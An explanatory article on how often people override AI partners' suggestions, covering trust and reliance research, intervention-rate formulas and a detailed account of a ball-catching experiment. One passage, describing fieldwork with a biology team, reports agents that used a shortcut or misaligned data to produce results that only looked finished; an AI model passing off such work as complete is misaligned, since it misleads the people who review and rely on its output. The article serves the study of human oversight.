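# When People Override an AI Partner's Suggestions, and What Intervention Rates Show About Trust and Learning

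## What does it mean to override an AI partner?

Psychologists use the term joint action when two or more agents coordinate their actions to bring about a shared result, as when two people carry a table downstairs. One of the agents can be a machine. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes teams in which people and software agents pursue shared goals, divide responsibilities and keep coordinating as they work. Often the machine suggests a line of code, a diagnosis or a place to stand to catch a ball, and the person decides whether to accept the suggestion or change it.

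A person overrides an AI partner, or intervenes, when they change or reject what it suggested or was already doing. The intervention rate is the share of suggestions on which a person intervenes. Researchers use it to study how people judge a partner's ability, partly because it measures behavior rather than self-reports.

### One round, at a desk and in a laboratory

A round begins when the AI partner makes a suggestion. The person accepts, adjusts, or replaces it. The outcome of that choice can appear immediately or weeks later. The person then knows a little more when the next suggestion arrives.

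Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is an everyday case. In its original default setting, the agent asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix how a website displays dates, and it proposes an edit. The programmer can approve the edit, refuse it and say what to do instead, or approve it and later rewrite half of it by hand. The tests pass or fail, and the agent proposes its next step. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, reports that a typical session has four exchanges, with each user prompt setting off around ten actions by the agent.

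Laboratory versions reduce the work to a single judgment. In *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* (2021), participants estimated the length of a stimulus on a tablet and then saw the estimate of a partner, either a robot or a computer, whose answers the experimenters simulated. They then made a final decision by choosing any position between the two estimates. For example, a person who began at 10 centimetres, saw 14 and settled on 11 would have moved a quarter of the way towards the partner's estimate.

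The laboratory round differs from the programmer's in two ways. First, the participant answers before seeing the suggestion, so the experimenters know what that person would have chosen alone, which a log of approved edits does not record. Second, the answers lie on a scale, so an intervention has a size as well as a frequency. This size, called the intervention magnitude, is the distance between the final choice and the suggestion.

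### Correcting, checking and waving through

Accepting a suggestion means only letting it stand. A programmer who reads an edit line by line and finds nothing wrong accepts it, and so does one who never reads it. The second programmer is showing passive deference, which is accepting a suggestion without forming one's own judgment of it. Active correction is intervening because one judges the suggestion wrong or unsuitable. Some interventions are not active correction, as when a programmer renames every variable out of habit.

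Makers of coding tools have found passive deference to be a problem in practice. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report the same among users of Cursor, a rival to Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts that asked permission for a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

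Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reader would approve too. A plan gives a person more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder. Both companies were introducing automated reviewers to replace the prompts, so they had reason to emphasize the prompts' weaknesses.

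People can also defer to an AI when they have a view of their own. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. Someone who agrees with a suggestion may therefore never check how the partner reached it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliability is how often the partner's suggestions are right, or how close they come to being right. It depends on the task as well as the partner, so an assistant can be excellent at one programming language and poor at another.

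In *Trust in automation* (2004), an influential review, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Other researchers define it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See avoid that definition because they want to distinguish the stages of a sequence they take from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude towards the partner, and reliance is the behaviour of letting the partner's output determine or shape the final choice.

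People can trust an automated system and still not use it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload, perceived risk and confidence in one's own skill also affect the decision. Lee and See also mention people who knowingly accept worse results for a while to find out how the system behaves, which is not a sign of distrust.

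People may rely more on a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and think-aloud sessions with students, found that they had low trust in AI answers but relied on them heavily. Their trust in teaching assistants and instructors was high, but they relied on them little because social barriers kept them from asking.

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and physiological signals, and also with behaviour such as how often a person agrees with the system. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the behavioural measures assume people who trust a system follow it more and supervise it less. The students are a counterexample to the first part of this assumption. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that when a person and an AI system would have given the same answer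 anyway, their agreement does not show whether the person relied on the system.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a partner, or reliance on it, matches the partner's reliability. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They distinguish calibration from resolution. When resolution is poor, large changes in what the system can do produce only small changes in trust.

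*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several signs of over-reliance, the simplest being an acceptance rate higher than the system's accuracy. But the two rates can be equal even when a person judges suggestions no better than chance. If a partner is right on 80 of 100 suggestions and a person accepts 80 of the 100 at random, that person will, on average, accept 16 of the 20 wrong suggestions and reject 16 of the 80 correct ones. For this reason, the paper also compares acceptance of incorrect suggestions with acceptance of correct ones.

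### Approving, interrupting and handing over

How often people intervene depends heavily on when in the process they can do so. Three arrangements are common, and their intervention rates are not interchangeable.

Under step-by-step approval, a suggestion takes effect only after the person agrees, so every suggestion gets one recorded answer. The 97% approval rate for permission prompts, which implies a 3% rejection rate, was measured under this arrangement.

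Alternatively, the agent acts on its own while the person can watch and stop it. Not intervening then counts as acceptance, even if the person wasn't paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how often users interrupted a turn, the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. New users interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users around 9%. Some users stopped the agent because it was slow or because they already had enough help to carry on alone, so an interruption isn't always a correction.

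Finally, a person can hand over a whole task and look only at the result. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, did fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests agents in roughly this way. The team runs an agent on a laboratory task under fixed conditions, then examines the outputs, logs and failures. Closer review sometimes revealed that an agent had used a shortcut or misaligned data to produce a result that looked finished. The intervention rate during such work is zero regardless of what people think of the agent, so the only overrides left to count are results that people reject or redo.

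An intervention rate can vary widely depending on whether it is counted per action, per turn or per task. If a person objects to exactly one action in a session of four turns with ten actions each, the rate is 2.5% per action and 25% per turn. If that objection leads the person to send back the finished task, the rate per task is 100%.

Developers also choose this arrangement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default on most individual and team plans. An automated check now reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks something, the agent usually finds another route or asks the user. This default removes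 most permission prompts, so users reject fewer actions even if their opinion of the agent hasn't changed.

A chance to intervene means little by itself, because a person may not be able to tell when to use it. Passi and Singh argue that a person also needs to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it.

### Where the question came from

Research on when people override machines predates present-day AI. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, which the operators could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. The researchers introduced faults and watched who took over, and when. An intervention in these studies meant switching from automatic to manual control, a much coarser action than editing a suggestion.

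Lee and Moray published the work in 1992 and 1994. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with the plant. A statistical model that combined operators' trust in the controllers, their confidence in their own manual control, and each person's standing bias explained between 61% and 87% of the variance in their use of automation. Trust alone did not account for what they did. A fault affected trust over several trials. Operators also looked more often at the controllers they distrusted, so trust affected how closely they checked as well as whether they took over.

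In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the field's terms for the two errors people make in relying on automation, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

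In psychological studies of advice taking, participants answer a question, hear someone else's answer and may then revise their own. The length-estimation experiment follows this pattern. The adviser was traditionally another person, but *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021) compared human and artificial advisers. It found that a robot swayed participants more than a human peer or a computer did, although all three were about equally accurate. People evidently start the first round with expectations about a partner, before they have seen how it performs.

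### Learning the partner and learning the task

Over many rounds, a person can learn how good the partner is at different parts of the task, and also how to do the task themselves. Both kinds of learning change the intervention rate, sometimes in opposite directions.

Intervening can keep people from learning how well a partner performs. An operator who runs a pump by hand cannot see how the automatic controller would have run it. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason trust did not fully recover in the 1992 experiments when the automation improved. A partner that only makes suggestions is easier to observe because people can see a proposal even if they reject it, but they usually can't see what its outcome would have been. For example, a programmer who rewrites an edit rarely finds out whether the original would have passed the tests.

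A different difficulty arises when people are still learning the task, as in *Let people fail!* (2024). At each step, a participant picked an action, a computer or humanoid robot suggested one, and the participant either confirmed the original choice or switched. The researchers distinguished steps where the two agreed from the start, steps where the participant kept a different choice, and steps where the participant followed the agent. When the computer gave contrastive explanations (why this action and not that one), participants moved faster, and the study describes their behaviour as automatised. Someone learning this way could finish training with a record of good moves but little ability to choose them without help.

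A programmer new to Rust might accept nearly every edit an AI agent makes because they cannot recognise the bad ones. Six months later they can, so they correct more of them, even though the agent is no worse and their opinion of it has not fallen. They may also have learned that the agent writes good tests and stopped changing those, so their overall intervention rate could rise, fall or stay flat. Anthropic's study of expertise in coding sessions also treats skill as specific to the task, and it counts a tendency to correct the agent as one sign of expertise. In the pasteurisation plant, by contrast, taking over was mainly evidence of how an operator's trust in the controllers compared with their confidence in themselves.

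## How is an intervention rate measured?

The plain intervention rate is a simple fraction:

intervention rate = suggestions changed or rejected ÷ suggestions made

Suppose a partner makes 12 suggestions, 9 of them right and 3 wrong, and the person changes two of each kind. The plain rate is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. It doesn't show whether the four changes were good ones. A researcher who knows the right answers can find out by calculating two more rates:

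rate on right suggestions = right suggestions changed ÷ right suggestions made

rate on wrong suggestions = wrong suggestions changed ÷ wrong suggestions made

In this block they come to 2 ÷ 9, or 22%, and 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. The person can tell good suggestions from bad to some extent, since they changed the bad ones three times as often. Other people could arrive at the same plain rate without that ability:

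| Person | Right suggestions changed | Wrong suggestions changed | Plain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 9 (22%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 33% |
| B | 3 of 9 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 33% |
| C | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0 of 3 (0%) | 33% |

Person B does no better than someone who changes every third suggestion without reading it. Person C would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

The plain rate also depends on the partner's reliability, written here as a share *r*:

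plain rate = *r* × rate on right suggestions + (1 − *r*) × rate on wrong suggestions

For person A, *r* is 0.75, and the sum is 33%. If only 3 of the partner's 12 suggestions were right and person A went on judging exactly as before, the plain rate would rise to 56%. The rate can therefore rise without the person becoming more critical, and it can fall as the partner improves without trust having grown.

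If a block contains only three wrong suggestions, the intervention rate on them can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Experimenters can get a steadier rate by making the partner wrong more often. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave each participant AI answers to eight medical questions, four right and four wrong. But a partner that is wrong this often is much less reliable than one most people would choose to work with.

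### Counting only the disagreements

Experimenters can ask for a person's own answer before showing the partner's suggestion, then look only at the trials where the two differ. This excludes cases in which the person would have given the partner's answer anyway.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. Half the participants then saw the AI's prediction. If it differed from their own, they chose which of the two to submit, and if it matched, the software submitted it for them. The researchers calculated two percentages:

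switch percentage = disagreements in which the person adopted the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements

agreement percentage = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers

The plain intervention rate is 100% minus the agreement percentage. Zhang and colleagues consider the switch percentage a stricter measure of trust, because it rises only when a person gives up their own answer. Other researchers call this measure the switch fraction or switch rate.

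The two measures can look like results from different experiments. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used a similar income task in which 30 people each had one AI adviser. Final answers matched the AI's 86% of the time, but people switched in only 54% of disagreements. In terms of intervention, they overrode the AI in 14% of all cases and 46% of disagreements. If nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, a simple equation connects the figures:

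intervention rate = share of cases with initial disagreement × (1 − switch fraction)

Solving it gives an initial disagreement in about 30% of cases. In the other 70% there was nothing to override.

Whether a study finds an effect can depend on the measure it uses. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared three groups of nine people, who saw the AI's answer alone, with its confidence score, or with an explanation. The groups differed detectably in switch percentage but not in agreement percentage, because agreement percentage also counts cases where the person and the AI already agreed, which diluted the difference.

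Switching isn't always wise, however. People who know a subject well will disagree with the AI mostly when it is wrong, and they should rarely switch. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore divides the disagreements by who was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to a right AI answer ÷ disagreements in which the AI was right and the person wrong

relative self-reliance = own right answers kept ÷ disagreements in which the person was right and the AI wrong

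In a hypothetical set of ten disagreements, the AI is right in six and the person is right in four. The person switches to the AI's answer in five of the six and in three of the four. Relative AI reliance is 83%, but relative self-reliance is only 25%. The switch fraction, 80%, doesn't show how rarely the person kept their own correct answers.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts the mistakes instead. It defines over-reliance as the share of disagreements with a wrong AI in which the person switched to the AI's answer, and under-reliance as the share of disagreements with a correct AI in which the person did not switch. In the example, these rates are 75% and 17%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes a wider definition, which it calls the traditional view, in which accepting a wrong suggestion is over-reliance even if the person had made the same mistake alone. Over-reliance figures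 from two studies are comparable only if both used the same denominator.

### Measuring how far people move

When choices lie on a scale, a researcher can also measure the intervention magnitude:

intervention magnitude = distance between the final choice and the suggestion

In *How do people incorporate advice from artificial agents when making physical judgments?* (Brockbank, Wang and colleagues, 2022), participants played a game in which an AI partner moved a paddle to where it predicted a ball would land, and they could leave the paddle there or move it. The study measured how far people moved the paddle, in degrees around a circle, and averaged this over only the trials on which they intervened. If someone moves the paddle by 10 degrees on half the trials, the average is 10 degrees by that method and 5 degrees over all trials.

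Magnitude is hard to interpret without knowing where the person would have started. If their own answer was already close to the suggestion, they can ignore it completely and still end up nearby. Weight of advice takes the starting point into account:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a person first answers 40, sees advice of 60 and gives a final answer of 55, their weight of advice is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75, because they moved three quarters of the way to the advice. The intervention magnitude, which is the gap between the advice and the final answer, is 5. Another person starts at 58, sees the same advice and settles on 58.5. Their weight of advice is 0.25 and their intervention magnitude is 1.5. Judged by magnitude alone, the second person would seem to have followed the advice more closely.

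A weight of 0 means the person kept their first answer, and 1 means they adopted the advice exactly. Negative values mean they moved away from the advice. The measure can give extreme values when the first answer is close to the advice, because the denominator is then tiny. For example, someone who starts at 59, sees advice of 60 and ends at 65 has a weight of 6. If the first answer equals the advice, the weight is undefined.

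Researchers usually cap the size of the weight at 1. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) allowed values up to 5. Participants moved a slider between two labels, such as two cities where a photograph might have been taken, to show which they believed and how strongly. After seeing the advice, some moved the slider past the advised position, toward greater certainty, and a cap of 1 would have hidden this.

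An average weight of 0.5 on advice can mean that everyone moved halfway toward it, or that half the people adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. Vodrahalli and colleagues measured separately whether people changed their answers and by how much. They gave people identical advice labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. The label affected how often people changed their answers, but it made little difference to how those who did change used the advice.

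### Alarms and all-clears

Some partners don't propose an answer on a scale or pick from a list. They watch for a danger and either raise an alarm or report that nothing is wrong. For these systems researchers often keep two acceptance rates apart:

compliance = alarms the person confirmed ÷ alarms the system raised

reliance = all-clears the person accepted ÷ all-clears the system gave

Reliance here is narrower than in its usual sense and covers only responses to all-clears. Responses to alarms are treated separately because the two messages can differ in quality. A detector sensitive enough never to miss a gun will raise many false alarms, so a sensible operator would accept nearly all its all-clears but question its alarms.

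Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested such a detector with students and certified airport screeners, who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images. They put the reliability of its alarms at 75% and of its all-clears at 100%. Screeners complied with 76% of alarms and accepted 96% of all-clears, while students complied with 58% and accepted 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues take the close match between the screeners' rates and the detector's reliability as a sign that screeners estimated that reliability better than students did. But a close match doesn't show that screeners complied with the correct alarms. Screeners and students gave the detector similar trust ratings.

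### Choices that move the number

All these formulas need a rule for what counts as a change. Brockbank and colleagues counted any adjustment of the paddle, so a slight nudge affected the rate as much as a move across the circle. Vodrahalli and colleagues counted only movements of at least 3.5% of the slider's length, the width of its knob. This keeps a slip of the hand from counting as a response to advice, but it also discards small, deliberate changes. Setting a rule is harder for written work, where correcting one wrong character in an AI's code edit may matter more than restyling the whole edit.

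The intervention rate also depends on the default. In the ball game, the paddle started at the partner's suggestion. People could accept it with one press of the space bar, but to change it they first had to move the paddle with the arrow keys. In the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied, people had to choose between two answers, and neither was preselected. A tired or hurried person will probably intervene less in the first design than in the second, even if they judge the partner the same way.

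To report a weapon in the X-ray task, participants had to mark it in the image before the "Not OK" button would work. Clearing a bag took one click, and if 20 seconds passed without an answer, the software recorded "no target". Overriding an alarm was therefore easier than confirming it, and a person could accept an all-clear by doing nothing. The extra effort and the default would both tend to lower compliance and raise reliance. Students felt more time pressure than screeners, so time-outs may partly explain why the students complied less.

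*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies, of which 20 asked people to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and 4 showed the suggestion from the start, with some doing both. Researchers need that first answer to calculate the switch fraction and the weight of advice, but not the plain rate, the rates on right and wrong suggestions, or the magnitude. Outside experiments, few people write down their own solution before looking at an AI's. Doing so makes them think about the problem and may leave them attached to what they wrote, so an intervention rate measured this way may not carry over to everyday work.

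Even measures with the same name can have different denominators. Zhang and colleagues hid the AI's prediction from half their participants, who had to decide whether to delegate each case without knowing if the AI disagreed with them. For this group, the switch percentage was the share of all trials on which they delegated, rather than the share of visible disagreements. Leaving people out also changes the rate. Three of the 15 screeners who could use the X-ray detector kept it switched off throughout, so they had no suggestions to reject. The compliance and reliance figures exclude them, although they rejected the detector more thoroughly than anyone else in the study.

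Interventions with AI agents can be counted per session, as well as per action, turn or task, but interpreting a count per session requires knowing how much happened in the session. Anthropic found that the average number of human interventions per session among its own employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. It also found that more experienced Claude Code users interrupted a larger share of turns. These results come from different groups of people, but both could hold for a single group. If sessions shrank from 60 turns to 30, a fall from 5.4 interventions to 3.3 would be a rise from 9% of turns to 11%.

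A group's intervention rate can be calculated by averaging each person's rate or by pooling everyone's suggestions. Suppose one user changes 5 of 10 suggestions and another changes 9 of 90. The average of their rates is 30%, but the pooled rate is 14%. The average gives each user equal weight, while the pooled rate gives each suggestion equal weight, so the heaviest users can dominate it in product records. The two rates are equal in an experiment where everyone sees the same number of suggestions.

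### Following the rate over time

Researchers divide a session's trials into blocks and calculate an intervention rate for each, because a single rate for the whole session can't show learning. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that most studies measure one-off interactions and few examine how reliance develops as the partner's performance changes.

Brockbank and colleagues split 96 trials into eight blocks of 12, though players couldn't see the divisions between blocks. Each block included one launch from each of 12 equal sections of the circle, in random order. Some participants had a partner whose accuracy improved or worsened from one block to the next. Each block also included one planted-error trial.

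Short blocks follow change closely, but they are noisy. With 12 trials, one decision moves a person's rate by about 8 percentage points. Someone with a steady one-in-three chance of intervening will often intervene on 17% of trials in one block and 50% in another by luck. Researchers can see the trend only by combining data from many people, and a statistical model does this more carefully than a plot of averages.

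The usual choice is a mixed-effects logistic model. It is logistic because the outcome on each trial is yes or no, and mixed-effects because it combines effects common to everyone with effects particular to each person. For two kinds of partner, reliable and improving, it looks like this:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = b₀ + b₁ × block + b₂ × improving + b₃ × block × improving + uᵢ

Here *p* is the probability that person *i* intervenes on a trial, and *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the odds. Block runs from 0 to 7, and "improving" is 1 for people with the improving partner and 0 for the others. Some invented values show what each coefficient does.

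The coefficient b₀ sets the starting level for a typical person with the reliable partner. If it is 0, the person intervenes on 50% of trials in the first block. The coefficient b₁ is the change per block with that partner. A value of 0.2 multiplies the odds of intervening by about 1.22 each block, which raises the rate from 50% to 80% by the eighth block. The coefficient b₂ is the difference between the partners in the first block. A value of 0.7 means people with the improving partner start at 67% rather than 50%.

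The interaction, b₃, is the difference between the two trends. If it is −0.3, the change per block with the improving partner is 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1, and the rate falls from 67% to 50%. This coefficient is the most directly relevant to whether people respond differently to different partners over time. With four kinds of partner, as in the ball game, the model has three coefficients like b₂ and three like b₃. A statistical test of all three interactions together can show that some of the trends differ, but not which ones.

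Finally, uᵢ is the person's tendency to intervene more or less than others. Someone with a value of 1 would begin at 73% with the reliable partner instead of 50%. Without this term, the model would treat 96 choices by one person as if 96 people had made one choice each, and the results would look more certain than they are. Villavicencio and colleagues also included a term for each question to allow for some questions drawing more agreement than others.

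The coefficients describe trends but do not explain them, since people may be learning about the task as well as about the partner. A negative interaction for an improving partner may also arise only because the partner makes fewer mistakes to correct. Researchers can account for this by adding the size of each suggestion's error to the model, or by using planted-error trials, which keep the error the same for every partner.

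The equation above also gives everyone with the same partner the same trend, and only their starting levels differ. Suppose all participants start by intervening on 50% of trials, then half rise to 80% and the rest fall to 20%. The average stays at 50% and the estimated trend is zero, although everyone's rate changed by 30 percentage points. Fitting a separate slope for each person would reveal this. Brockbank and colleagues included such slopes in their analysis of the planted-error trials. Villavicencio and colleagues left them out because eight yes-or-no answers per person were too few to estimate them reliably.

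Product records can also hide trends because new users keep joining. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code stayed at about 45 seconds for months. It says one would expect this of a fast-growing product, since newcomers give the agent less latitude. An intervention rate can stay flat for the same reason. Suppose every user interrupts 5% of turns as a beginner and 9% once experienced, and beginners always account for half of all turns. The overall rate would be 7% every month. A researcher would have to follow the same users from their first session onwards to see that each of them was interrupting more.

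## What happened when people and an AI partner caught a ball together?

Brockbank and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego and Stanford, built a ball game that combines several of these measures in one experiment, and they controlled how reliable each partner was. They wanted to know how people judge a partner's competence over many rounds, including when the partner gets better or worse. They recruited 256 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analyzed the 244 whose sessions ran without technical problems. A session took about 25 minutes.

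### The game and the partners

In each round, a small animation showed the AI partner "thinking" while it moved the paddle to the point on the edge of a circle where it suggested the ball would land. The player kept or changed that position, then launched the ball. The game then showed the ball's path and whether the paddle caught it.

If the player moved the paddle, a gray mark stayed at the AI's suggested position. The player could compare the mark with where the ball landed, and so judge even rejected suggestions.

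The partner was a simple program rather than a trained model. It already knew where the ball would land and made each suggestion by adding a random error to that position. The errors came from a von Mises distribution, a version of the bell curve for angles on a circle, and a wider distribution made a worse partner. A partner's accuracy did not depend on the launch, so a player could learn only how far off its suggestions tended to be and whether that was changing.

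The researchers chose the reliable partner's spread so that its suggestions would catch the ball about 80% of the time, and the unreliable partner's so that its suggestions would catch it about 20% of the time. The improving partner started with the unreliable partner's spread, which the program narrowed by a fixed amount every 12 trials until it matched the reliable partner's in the final block. The worsening partner went through the same steps in reverse. These changes didn't depend on what the player did, so the improving partner only appeared to learn. Fifty-seven people played with the reliable partner, 67 with the unreliable one, 65 with the improving one and 55 with the worsening one.

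The paper gives the two spreads as σ² ≈ 10 degrees and σ² ≈ 48 degrees. The symbol σ² usually means a variance, but these numbers behave like standard deviations. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the center, and 20% lie within 0.253. The success rates therefore imply how far the paddle reaches on either side of its middle:

reach, from the reliable partner = 1.28 × 10 = 12.8 degrees

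reach, from the unreliable partner = 0.253 × 48 = 12.1 degrees

Both partners used the same paddle, so the two answers should agree, and they nearly do. If the numbers were variances, the standard deviations would be 3.2 and 6.9 degrees, and the paddle would have to reach about 4 degrees for one partner and less than 2 for the other.

On the planted-error trial in each block, the program put the suggestion about 16 degrees from the landing point. The paddle would miss if the player left it there, but moving it about 4 degrees in the right direction was enough to catch the ball. Players didn't know about these trials.

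### The players improved

Across all conditions, players caught 73.8% of the balls. They caught 55.9% in the first block and 82.8% in the last.

Changes in the partners' accuracy can explain little of this improvement. In the first block, 112 of the 244 players had a partner at its most accurate, and in the last block 122 did. If everyone had accepted every suggestion, they would have caught about 44% of the balls in the first block and 46% in the last, counting the planted errors as misses. The players must have become better at predicting where the ball would land. In the last block, they caught more balls on average than they would have by accepting every suggestion from the reliable partner, even though half of them had a partner at its least accurate.

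The experiment can't show whether the partners helped people learn, because nobody played alone. Good suggestions may have helped players learn where balls tend to land, or may have made it unnecessary for them to work it out. Brockbank and colleagues say that comparing these players with people who play alone would provide the missing baseline.

### Players overrode even the reliable partner

Players intervened often with every partner. The paper shows the average rates only in a graph, with a scale that runs from 50% to 100%.

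Many of the interventions with the reliable partner were unnecessary. About 27% of its suggestions would have missed the ball, including the planted errors, so someone who intervened on half of the trials must have changed suggestions that would have worked on at least 23% of trials. These changes may still have been sensible, since a player who thinks the paddle is 8 degrees off has good reason to center it.

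Intervention rates also rose across the blocks of the session (χ²(1) = 226.2, p < 0.001), and the trend differed between partners (χ²(3) = 404.8, p < 0.001). Brockbank and colleagues tested both effects with a mixed-effects logistic model, the kind described in the previous section. The χ² statistic measures how much a term improves the model's fit.

Intervention rates rose even for the reliable and unreliable partners, whose accuracy never changed. Brockbank and colleagues think the most likely reason is that players were getting better at the task, which fits the increase in catches. For example, a player who can predict the landing point to within 5 degrees has more reason to move a paddle that looks 10 degrees off than a beginner who can predict it only to within 30.

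The difference in trends is weaker evidence that players were learning about their partners, because the improving partner needed less correction in later blocks and the worsening partner needed more.

### Final positions were pulled toward the suggestion

The researchers also examined the error in the paddle's final position, counting it as positive if the paddle ended up on the suggestion's side of the landing point and negative if it ended up on the other side. For example, if the ball lands at 90 degrees and the partner suggests 120, a final position of 95 is an error of +5 and 85 is an error of −5. Players who ignored the suggestion should have erred equally in both directions, for an average near zero.

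The average was above zero in all four conditions (p < 0.001 in each), so even the unreliable partner influenced where people put the paddle. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking on health questions, cites older experiments with a similar result, in which people estimated quantities after receiving advice. Advice they considered perfect shifted their final estimates by almost 50%, and bad advice still shifted them by about 10%.

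The paper reports a t statistic for each condition. Dividing it by the square root of the number of players gives the average pull relative to how much the pull varied between players. This ratio is 2.1 for the reliable partner, 1.9 for the worsening one, 1.5 for the improving one and 1.0 for the unreliable one. The pull was therefore most consistent across players when the partner was reliable. These ratios don't measure how much weight players gave the advice, partly because the unreliable partner's suggestions were usually much further from the landing point.

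Brockbank and colleagues describe the pull as anchoring toward the partner's recommendation. Some of it could have come from how the game worked. A player who leaves a suggestion alone because it looks close enough takes on the partner's whole error, which counts as a pull. Players who move the paddle start from the suggestion and can stop as soon as the paddle covers the spot where they expect the ball, so they will tend to stop on the suggestion's side of that spot. Researchers could test this by starting the paddle in the same positions without telling players that a partner had chosen them.

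### The same error from different partners

Players with different partners also differed in how far they moved the paddle for a given size of error (χ²(3) = 293.8, p < 0.001). But the unreliable partner made many large errors and the reliable partner made few, so Brockbank and colleagues used the planted-error trials for a fairer comparison.

On these trials, people with the reliable partner intervened less often than people with the unreliable or improving partner. When they did intervene, they moved the paddle less. People with the worsening partner also moved it less than people with the unreliable partner. The differences among the four partners were significant overall, both for how often people intervened (χ²(3) = 16.5, p < 0.001) and for how far they moved the paddle (χ²(3) = 28.3, p < 0.001). The paper reports these comparisons between pairs of partners:

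| Partners compared | How often people intervened | How far they moved the paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable and reliable | p = 0.01 | p < 0.001 |
| Improving and reliable | p = 0.003 | p < 0.001 |
| Unreliable and worsening | no difference reported | p = 0.005 |
| Improving and worsening | no difference reported | no difference reported |

This is the study's best evidence that people take a partner's record into account. The error was the same size in every condition, so the quality of the current suggestion can't explain the differences.

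The effect seems to have been modest, however. The graph of intervention rates on planted-error trials starts at 70%, which suggests that players intervened on most of these trials even with the reliable partner. The graph of distances runs from 12 to 20 degrees. People with the unreliable and improving partners moved the paddle by close to the ideal 16 degrees, and the others moved it less. A somewhat smaller move in the right direction would usually still have caught the ball, so the extra deference probably caused few missed catches once players had decided to intervene.

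The planted errors were less typical of the reliable partner, which made errors of 16 degrees or more on about one ordinary trial in nine, compared with about three in four for the unreliable partner. If players had compared each suggestion with the partner's usual standard, they should have found the planted error more suspicious when it came from the reliable partner. But players corrected the reliable partner's planted errors less often, so this kind of contrast can't explain the result.

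Practice could explain some of it. People with an unreliable partner had to move the paddle on most rounds, so they may have become better at predicting where the ball would land, or just got used to pressing the arrow keys. Planted-error trials make the suggestions equal without removing these differences in skill and habit. Everyone watched every ball land, which probably kept the differences in skill small. Researchers could measure those that remain by occasionally asking players to place the paddle before seeing a suggestion.

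The result may also depend on feedback, because players saw the landing point after every round. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the researchers measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no advantage for the chatbot with the better record. People may be much worse at judging a partner when they can't see how its suggestions turn out.

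### Partners that got better or worse

The improving and worsening partners had the same eight levels of accuracy in opposite order. On the planted-error trials, people treated the improving partner much like the unreliable one, but treated the worsening partner more like the reliable one. Brockbank and colleagues suggest that people may have given more weight to early trials when judging these partners, but say this needs further work.

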